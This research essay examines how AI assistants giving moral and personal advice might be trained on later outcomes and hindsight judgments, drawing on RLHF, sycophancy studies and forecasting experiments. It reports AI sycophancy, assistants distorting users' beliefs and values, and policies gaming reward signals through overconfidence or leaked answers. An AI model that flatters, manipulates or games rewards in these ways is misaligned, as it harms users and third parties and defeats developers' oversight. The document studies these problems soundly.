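# Training AI moral judgment on later outcomes and hindsight

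## Rewarding an AI now or later: the basic ideas

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings, which people usually give as soon as they have read an answer. Such a rating is *immediate approval*, a judgment made before anyone knows the answer's consequences. Researchers have proposed rewarding the model later instead, based on what then happens, what people say once they know how things turned out, or a simulated version of either. These proposals apply mostly to advice, because its value depends so heavily on its consequences. Moral advice is a hard case because people who agree on every consequence can still disagree about whether the advice was right.

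Suppose a woman learns that a close friend's partner is having an affair, and she asks an AI assistant whether to tell the friend. The assistant advises her to do it soon and in private, and suggests an opening sentence. The answer is clear and kind, so she feels relieved and presses the thumbs-up button. A year later, the friend has left the partner and has also stopped speaking to her. Such questions are now common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen even a year earlier.

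### From a rating to a trained model

The usual way of turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person marks the best one. In the affair example, one answer might advise telling the friend and another might advise waiting.

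Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts a judge's verdicts. It gives each answer a single score, r. In the most common version, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

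The last step changes the assistant, which engineers call the *policy* because it is a rule that turns situations into answers. The policy generates a batch of answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person needs to read the answers at this stage. If raters tended to like reassurance, the policy will drift towards reassurance, even in conversations unlike any the raters saw.

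The woman's thumbs-up can be used as a reward in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and it judged that user feedback had probably contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

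Even in a careful comparison, the answer a rater picks is often just better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert points out. If both answers about the affair are bad advice, one of them still wins. The resulting score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers care about. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip the proxy because a program can check whether the answer is correct, but no one has a program that can check advice about the affair.

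### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

Someone rating a limerick has everything she needs on the screen. Someone rating advice does not. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build their analysis on this difference: the value of an assistant's output to a user often lies in the decisions the user goes on to make and in what those decisions bring about. To rate the advice at once, the woman has to guess. In simplified form, her rating is an expected value:

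immediate rating ≈ sum over outcomes o of p(o) × v(o)

Here each o is one way the coming year might go, p(o) is how likely she thinks it is, and v(o) is how good or bad she thinks it would be. Liang and colleagues call the full version, which adds up benefits and harms over time, the human's foresight value.

The weak point is p, because it depends on her beliefs at the end of the conversation, which the assistant has just been shaping. If the assistant assures her that the friend will be grateful, she will think a happy ending is more likely and give a higher rating, but the friend's actual reaction won't change. Training on such ratings therefore rewards both good advice and rosy predictions about it. Having a paid rater read the transcript doesn't remove the problem, because the rater sees the same assurances and knows less about the people involved.

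### Four kinds of later signal

Silver and Sutton call a rating of this kind "prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contrast it with grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while somebody who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward. For the affair, a later signal could take four forms.

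| Later signal | Who judges | What the judge sees | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event | Nobody judges the advice; a person or program checks a fact, such as whether the couple separated | Reports from after the conversation | Until the event happens or a deadline passes |
| Later verdict of a person affected | The woman, the friend or the partner | Their own lives since the conversation | Months or years |
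| Later reception by a community | Many people, none of whom acts as a rater | The advice, if it is public, and whatever they have learned since | Usually years |
| Judgment on simulated consequences | A person or a model | The conversation and an invented account of the year that followed | As long as the model needs to write it and the judge to read it |

The observed event is the cleanest of these. It is a *delayed outcome*, meaning something that happens later and that developers use to score an earlier answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast news events this way. The model read articles published up to a cut-off date and gave a probability that some event would occur. The events lay days to several weeks ahead. A separate model, which the training could not alter, then read later sources and decided whether the event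 had occurred, without seeing the forecast. The same method could reward an assistant for predicting that the couple would separate. It could not by itself reward the advice, because somebody would first have to decide whether a separation counts for or against it.

A person looking back can make that decision, which is called a *hindsight judgment*. Silver and Sutton count such reports as grounded even though they come from humans. Their examples include the cake, a user's tiredness after exercise and the pain of a headache. In each case, the same person takes the advice, experiences the result and reports on it. The affair involves at least three people, and the user who rates the advice may not have the most at stake. If the woman regrets speaking up but the friend is glad to know, a developer who asks only the user will record a failure.

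Some users already give verdicts of this kind without being asked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found users who had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". A developer who wanted to gather such verdicts systematically would have to choose a *hindsight horizon*, the period after the answer whose events the judge may consider. A month after the conversation, the woman might know only that there had been a terrible row. After a year she knows about the separation and the silence, and after five there might be a reconciliation. Her verdict on the same advice could change each time.

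A community's reception of a work can provide feedback without anyone being asked to rate it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treated citations as the research community's verdict on a scientific idea. They paired papers from the same field and period and marked the one with clearly more citations as preferred, which gave 720,341 comparisons. Much as in RLHF, they then trained a reward model to predict the preferred paper and a policy to propose research ideas that the reward model scores highly. They formally define impact as the sum of expected citations over all future years, but any real dataset can only count citations up to some date. Private advice leaves no comparable public record. The nearest equivalent might be how readers judge a published advice column decades later.

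Simulation avoids the wait. In *simulated hindsight*, as in the training method of Liang and colleagues, a *world model* predicts what would happen after a given action, and the judge reads the prediction before rating. The judge then depends on the world model's account of how friends react to such news.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an older robotics method with a confusingly similar name. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The algorithm stores the attempt as it happened and again as if the net had been where the puck went, so the robot learns from a failure how to reach a different goal. The method relabels the goal without revisiting any judgment about whether the action was good.

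### Wrong about the facts, wrong about what matters

Either of the two terms in the woman's forecast can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that the friendship survives, which she values at +1, and a 20% chance that it ends, which she values at −1. Her expected value is 0.6, so she presses thumbs-up. If the true chances were 40% and 60%, the same values would have given −0.2, and her mistake was a factual one about how likely each outcome was.

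Now suppose her probabilities were right. She still counted only the friendship, and gave no weight to the friend's interest in knowing the truth about his relationship or to what the partner might be owed. If those things matter, her *evaluative judgment* (her verdict on how good or bad the outcomes are) was mistaken, and better forecasting would not have corrected it.

Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or the person might have the facts right but come under pressure to rank economic needs above protecting the forest. In the second case, the researchers worry that the ranking is not the person's own. The full idea of an evaluative mistake is broader, since people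 can be entirely true to their own values and still give too little weight to something that matters.

Later evidence bears most directly on the factual mistake. After a year the woman knows whether the friend left and whether the friendship survived the news. The year's events don't settle how much a lost friendship should weigh against the friend's knowing the truth. To conclude from what happened that the advice was wrong, she needs a further evaluative assumption, a *bridge premise*. Living through the loss may well teach her something about what the friendship was worth, but it may also just change what she cares about, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

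### Moral truth and the price of waiting

In forecasting, the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which one can check a signal, becomes known once the event is reported. No such answer becomes available for the affair, so it is hard to tell how well these later signals track moral truth. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers that hold independently of what anyone thinks, and those who believe they do have no agreed procedure for finding them. A developer can measure whether a later verdict differs from an earlier one, but needs an argument to show that the later one is closer to the truth. That argument will probably differ depending on whether the signal is a separation, a friend's regret, a community's esteem or an invented future.

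Delay also makes training harder. A policy that has to wait a year for each reward learns slowly, and its developers may have replaced it by the time the reward comes. A person or an algorithm must also trace the result back to the answer that caused it, a problem that Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, date to work from 1961. They put leading models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. When the models failed to deliver full orders, customers ordered less in the following weeks without saying why. The models connected the falling orders to their own earlier shortfalls in writing in only 69 of the 323 runs with customers of this kind. Those models could query the business's records every morning, whereas in the affair the delay is a year and the reason for the friend's silence may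 not be recorded anywhere.

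## How people rate AI advice at once and after acting on it

People tend to approve of personal advice from an AI when they get it, but some rate it much lower after acting on it. The largest body of evidence comes from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. However, users who had come to believe something false and acted on it kept giving good ratings. Later feedback may therefore correct some bad advice but reward other bad advice.

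The cleanest test would be to ask the same person to rate the same advice twice, for example on the day the woman reads the answer about her friend's partner and again a year later. Liang and colleagues collected both immediate and later ratings in a shopping experiment with simulated outcomes. For personal and moral advice, the evidence is more scattered, and much of it compares different people.

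### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, drew their 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. They graded each one, from none to severe, for the risk that Claude would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those with little risk, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one graded the rest. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and the analysis of ratings puts its cutoff between those two.

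Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were graded moderate or severe in at least one of these categories, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users asked Claude over dozens of exchanges whether a partner was manipulative or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted each verdict. Others sent messages Claude had drafted without changing a word, and Claude sometimes also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

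To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings among risky conversations with the share across the whole set. They did the same for conversations where the text suggested that the harm had actually happened, for example because a user reported sending a message and regretting it.

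| What Claude might distort | Approval where the risk was moderate or severe | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Approval in the middle column was high in every subject area, but this does not prove that users were approving of bad advice. A value judgment can be correct even if it isn't the user's own. For example, a user who accepts Claude's verdict that a violent partner is abusive could fall into this group and be right to press thumbs-up.

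Ratings drop for value judgments and actions, but the table is weaker evidence than it seems that people like a script, send it, see what happens and change their minds. Nobody in the study rated the same advice twice, so the two columns compare different conversations and mostly different people. Some of the drop also comes from how harm was defined, as Sharma and colleagues point out. The grading model often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who have just written "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who sent Claude's message, was delighted with the reply and came back to say so would probably not count as a case. A developer therefore can't use the low ratings to estimate what share of people who act on such advice come to regret it.

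The value-judgment row matters most for moral advice, but it has the least evidence behind it. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case in which a user had visibly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. The low approval in that row comes entirely from the older set of rated conversations and may be based on few cases.

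The delay in this study is also short. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation that contained the advice. One typical remark was "I regretted it instantly". These users had already been rejected or blocked after sending their message, and their judgments are weak evidence of how people would rate the advice a year later.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 360 conversations likely to prompt an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and sampled 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger batches. The share of answers that took over the user's judgment hardly changed as the batches grew. The reward model didn't amplify this tendency as much as the thumbs data would suggest,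 but it didn't remove it either.

### Users who went on approving

Approval did not fall among users who had adopted false beliefs. About 50 of the December cases involved such beliefs, including that intelligence agencies were watching the user, that a dead person was alive and stalking them, and that a love interest had hidden feelings. These users cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation. Most still expressed belief rather than regret.

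The way the researchers identified cases also explains part of this result. They took remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that a user had adopted a belief, and someone who writes that will probably leave a good rating. But this method can't explain why serious consequences so often failed to change people's minds. In one common pattern, Claude had helped the user build a theory in which every new event counted as further proof.

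Suppose the assistant had told the woman, with no evidence, that her friend's partner was a manipulator who would try to turn the friend against her. A year later, the friend has stopped speaking to her. This looks like confirmation, so she may rate the advice more highly than she did on the first day. Her first rating relied on her guess about what would happen and her later one relies on her own account of what did happen, but the assistant influenced both the guess and the account.

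This limits what later feedback can do even when everyone gives it honestly. A bad outcome lowers a rating only if the person blames the advice for it. People can easily do that when a suggested script fails within the hour, but they may never do it when the advice gave them a false picture of another person's motives. If a developer trained a model on ratings given a year later, false reassurance that events soon disproved would earn a low reward, while a false story that the user still believed would earn a high one. The training could then favour falsehoods that last longer. Checking with someone outside the conversation, such as the friend, would catch some of these cases, but asking the user again would not.

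### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

The Claude data are observational, so they can't show whether the advice changed what people did or whether people who had already decided what to do sought advice that agreed with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments that randomly assigned a total of 1,604 participants to flattering or critical advice.

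In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four disputes in which the forum had blamed the person asking but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Each participant read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

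Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The second rating combined their agreement that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. On seven-point scales, people who imagined a dispute and read the flattering reply felt about 2.0 points more in the right and were about 1.5 points less willing to make amends. For people discussing their own conflicts, the differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the same AI again.

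When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, they added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgment equally in both cases. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person, which may partly explain the difference.

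All these measurements took place within minutes of the advice, so they include no later judgment of it. They show that people can immediately prefer an answer that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, but not whether the flattered participants were morally mistaken. The researchers could at least appeal to the forum's verdict on the imagined disputes. For the real ones, they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independently judged who was at fault. Some of the people who felt less inclined to apologise may therefore not have been in the wrong.

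Cheng and colleagues also left a neutral adviser out of their experiments, because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The gap they measured between flattery and criticism could therefore arise because flattery makes people stubborn or because criticism makes them contrite. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare flattering and neutral AI. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so both findings can be true, but criticism may have produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured.

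Newer models flatter less. An Anthropic study quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These improvements make flattery rarer but don't change how people rate it when they get it.

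### What people report weeks later

Ibrahim and colleagues, who include some of the researchers from the earlier experiments, ran a three-week study with 1,364 new participants. It came close to testing whether people tire of flattery as they see what it leads to. The researchers assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval might do some damage.

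Throughout the three weeks, participants with the flattering AI found their conversations more helpful than the others did and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. Over the same period, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than participants with the neutral AI, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in emotional well-being.

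If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who wants to train on later ratings. Participants rated their dealings with other people lower but kept rating the chatbot highly. A developer who asked them to look back on the advice would have received favorable reviews throughout the three weeks.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people to match the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

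Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those who had called their problem very severe still reported following the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

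The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back to their starting scores. In both groups, people who had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. But the researchers couldn't assign people to follow advice, and people ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

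Participants also answered a question close to a hindsight judgment: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice answered higher than those who didn't, by 1.00 points for personal advice and 0.98 for hobby advice. Used as a training reward, this answer would have scored hobby advice about as highly as personal advice. It seems to show that people did something and felt good about having done it, but to give little information about whether the advice was better than the alternatives.

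Familiarity can also raise later ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They rated it more useful and more competent with each session, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed flat. A rating could therefore be higher on the fifth day than on the first even if the advice had not improved and nobody had learned how it turned out. The researchers also measured regret about information shared and decisions made, and found no difference between personalised and ordinary chatbots. Every group received AI advice, so that comparison can't show whether the advice itself caused regret. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, the analysis covered only the 992 who finished all five and passed an attention check, and those who left may have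 liked the chatbot less.

Even perfect data on well-being would not show whether the advice was morally right. Apologising, for example, is often unpleasant but can still be right. Suppose the woman keeps quiet about the affair, sleeps well and scores highly on all ten questionnaires, while her friend spends five more years with a partner who is deceiving him. To conclude that she received good advice, a developer would have to assume that only the user's well-being counts, which few people would accept here. Yet none of these studies asked friends, partners or anyone else on the other side of a dispute how the advice had turned out for them.

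### Who comes back to report regret

Surveys like that of Luettgau and colleagues are expensive, and a developer with millions of users would be tempted to rely on the regrets people volunteer. The trouble is that regretful and contented users may not come back at the same rate. Let q be the true share of people who regret following some piece of advice, a the chance that a regretful person reports back, and b the chance that a contented one does. Then:

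share of reports that express regret = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Suppose 1,000 people send a difficult message that an AI drafted, and 300 of them (30%) regret it. If 10% of those who regret it return to complain and 2% of the satisfied users return to say thanks, the developer receives 30 complaints and 14 thank-yous, and the regret rate appears to be 68%. But if those who regret it give up on the assistant, so that only 2% of them return, compared with 10% of satisfied users, the developer receives 6 complaints and 70 thank-yous, and the regret rate appears to be 8%.

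A constant bias like this would do limited harm to training. If a and b were the same for all advice, advice that caused more regret would still have more regret reported, and a reward model could rank answers correctly. But the chance of reporting back surely depends on the advice. If the woman tells her friend and they argue, she may return to the same chat that night. If she says nothing, nothing prompts her to return. She might only regret it two years later, when the friend finds out that she knew, and by then she may not connect it with the chatbot. Volunteered reports of regret would therefore include the harms of speaking up far more often than the harms of keeping quiet, and a model trained on them would learn to recommend silence.

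Anthropic acknowledges a related bias in its thumbs data, since people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Contacting everyone on a fixed date, as Luettgau and colleagues did, removes most of the bias from who chooses to return. But some respondents' values would still have shifted because of the choice they made, and the user who ended a relationship over a false belief would probably rate the advice as excellent.

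## Learning from events and citations that came later

Users' later ratings can be wrong because the assistant has helped shape what they believe happened. Two working systems avoid this problem by using rewards that don't depend on user ratings. One is rewarded for forecasting news events, and the other for proposing research ideas preferred by a judge trained on citation counts. Both improved with training, but the forecasting reward is the better guide to truth because a reported event can settle whether a forecast was right, while citations only record how other researchers received a paper. Applying either reward to moral questions would require further assumptions.

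### Turning old news into training data

Turtel and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to forecast events using only news from before a cut-off date. An automated pipeline used those earlier articles to write yes-or-no questions that only later news could answer. Qwen reasoned in writing before giving a probability, and a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up what happened. Gemini never saw the forecasts, so Qwen could not raise its score by being persuasive. Any wrong answers from Gemini added noise to the training but gave Qwen nothing to exploit.

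The researchers discarded questions that Gemini could not answer with high confidence, which left 5,620. They trained on 5,120 of these, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested on forecasts dated February 2025 or later. All the training events were over before training began, so the researchers did not have to wait for outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live alternative, in which new questions keep arriving and real outcomes supply the reward.

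Training on old events only works if the model has no access to their outcomes. If a later article slips in, the model earns a high reward for finding the answer, and training makes it better at finding leaks. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, faced a harder version of this problem because their model searched the web. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cut-off and had a Claude model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome. These filters also limited what the model could read. In one example, on whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran, they rejected the first two pages it tried to open.

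### Why honest forecasts earn more

Turtel and colleagues used a reward called the log score:

reward = y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the policy gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so one of the two terms is always zero. A policy that gives a probability of 0.8 receives log(0.8), or −0.22, if the event happens, and log(0.2), or −1.61, if it doesn't. The highest possible reward is zero, which a policy receives when it is certain and right.

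Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6. A policy that says so earns this on average:

0.6 × log(0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.4) ≈ −0.67

If it exaggerates and says 0.8, it does worse:

0.6 × log(0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.2) ≈ −0.78

The same holds for any true chance q. The average reward is q·log(p) + (1 − q)·log(1 − p), and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p equals q. Statisticians call such a rule *strictly proper* because a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what she believes. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the reward were simply p when the event happened and 1 − p when it didn't, then for an event with a true chance of 0.6, saying 0.6 would earn 0.52 on average and saying 1.0 would earn 0.60, so the policy would learn to sound certain.

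The policy made four forecasts for each question, and the training algorithm compared each forecast's reward with the average reward of the four. It made forecasts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The table shows this calculation for four invented forecasts of an event whose true chance is 60%.

| Forecast | Relative reward if the event happens | Relative reward if it doesn't | Average over many such events | Average if the algorithm also divides by the spread |
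|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.41 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 | +0.22 | −0.50 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Training on the outcome of a single event rewards the wrong forecast. Suppose the event's true probability is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 gets a larger reward than the true probability would, and if it doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.5 does. Forecasting the true probability earns the most only on average, over many events of the same kind.

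A developer can easily lose this benefit, as the last column shows. A common version of the algorithm divides the relative rewards in each group by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Turtel and colleagues left that step out, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained in *AlphaBet* why it matters. In the example, the rewards are about twice as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division makes the penalty for overconfidence smaller relative to the bonus for a bold forecast that came true. For the forecast of 0.8, the penalty is more than twice the bonus before the division (0.50 against 0.22) but only slightly larger after it (1.47 against 1.27). With the division, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 beat the honest 0.6. When Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the step, both versions picked the right outcome about equally often, but the models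 trained with it gave probabilities that were too extreme.

### What the forecasters learned

Forecasters usually report results as a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, it scored 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. After training, it scored 0.179. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, and an untrained model about seven times larger scored 0.211.

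Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104, meaning that its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average before training and about 10 after. To measure this, the researchers grouped forecasts by stated probability and checked how often the events in each group occurred.

What counts as a good score depends heavily on the questions. Afifi and colleagues trained a model on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket, keeping only those on which bettors had been undecided, with prices between 10% and 90%. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. When the researchers let models see the market price, scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, about the same as the bettors' own score. Beating another model is therefore little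 evidence of skill without a comparison to a trivial strategy, whose score anyone can calculate from the real outcomes.

One event can also train more than one forecast. Ye and colleagues had their policy forecast the same question on several dates before the answer was known, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. This worked better than using one date per event, and it helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. In the affair example, whether the friendship survived the year could be used to score two forecasts, one from the day before the woman spoke up and one from a month later, when she knew how the first argument had gone.

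### Right for the wrong reasons

A reward based on outcomes doesn't depend on how the policy reached its forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. Attempts with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as attempts without. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, which is too strong for a sample of 30 questions. If a habit of thought makes forecasts worse, it should lower accuracy noticeably over thousands of events, even though luck can easily hide the effect over a few dozen.

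Their alternative ignored outcomes during training. A language model graded each stretch of research against a written rubric, for example on whether the policy had checked its sources and whether new evidence justified a change in probability. Invented facts received a reward of −1. This is close to immediate approval, since the grader had only the information the policy had at the time. On 126 Polymarket questions, the best model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.147, better than much larger models but worse than the market's 0.134.

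The researchers still needed later outcomes to check the rubric. They also applied it to a simpler set-up, in which the model kept all its notes in one long document and received a single grade at the end. With one of the two training algorithms they tried, accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 70% to 65%. They learned this by counting the mistakes after the events had happened, not from the rubric itself. A developer who wrote a rubric for good moral advice would have no equivalent count to check it against.

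### Learning which papers others will cite

No single event shows whether a research idea was good, so Tong and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of papers labelled by citations. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. This makes the labels more reliable, but the judge never trained on pairs with similar citation counts. The pairs also come mostly from physics (83%).

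The judge was itself a language model. It read the titles and abstracts of two papers, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which had more citations. It scored 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the researchers showed it every pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter version.

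| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers kept out of training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

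Most of these pairs were clear cases. In the first test, for instance, the winner had at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. A much more capable general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 81.6% on that test without training on the pairs.

The results on the 2025 papers show that the judge had learned more than a list of famous titles, since all its training papers came from earlier years. The gain was just as large on papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the release of the model the researchers started from. But the 2025 papers had only had about seven to nineteen months to collect citations. The test therefore shows only that the judge can predict a paper's early reception, whereas Tong and colleagues set out to capture its impact over all future years.

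A judge trained only on computer science papers improved by 6.5 percentage points on physics papers, compared with 16.8 for the judge trained on all fields. So some signs that a paper will be cited seem to be shared across fields, while others seem to be specific to a field and have to be learned there.

The judge might simply have learned to recognise well-known authors or popular topics. To test this, the researchers built 541 pairs in which both papers involved the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same quarter of the year, and another 245 pairs with closely matching topics. Judges of two sizes improved by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so neither a well-known author nor a popular broad topic explains the whole gain. However, some methods and phrases are more fashionable than others within a topic, and this kind of matching can't remove their effect.

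The judge's success on other measures is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues take it as evidence that the judge had learned something general about scientific value. They may be right, but a judge that had learned what attracts attention would also predict online attention well, and the researchers themselves distinguish attention from quality. Conference scores are a careful form of immediate approval, since reviewers give them before a paper has had much of a reception. The judge was trained on later citations, yet it predicted these scores better than it predicted citations. However, the score test used pairs from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, and in such clear cases the early and late verdicts may be largely the same. Training a second judge on reviewers' scores alone, and comparing how well the two predict citations, would show how much waiting for citations had added.

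### Ideas that nobody has tried

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a policy to write research ideas. The policy read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The researchers tested the trained policy by asking three large language models which of two ideas would be cited more. The models' majority vote favored the trained policy's idea over the untrained policy's 81.5% of the time.

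When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation pairs, the policy still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from writing the kind of abstract that a language model already rated highly. Citation training added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the ideas started from papers published later in the year.

Nobody carried out the ideas in this experiment, so none received a citation. The judge predicted how ideas would be received, and three other models then made the same kind of prediction. To support this test, Tong and colleagues report that the three models' majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But the abstracts of those papers were written after the work was done, while a policy can describe any result without doing the work.

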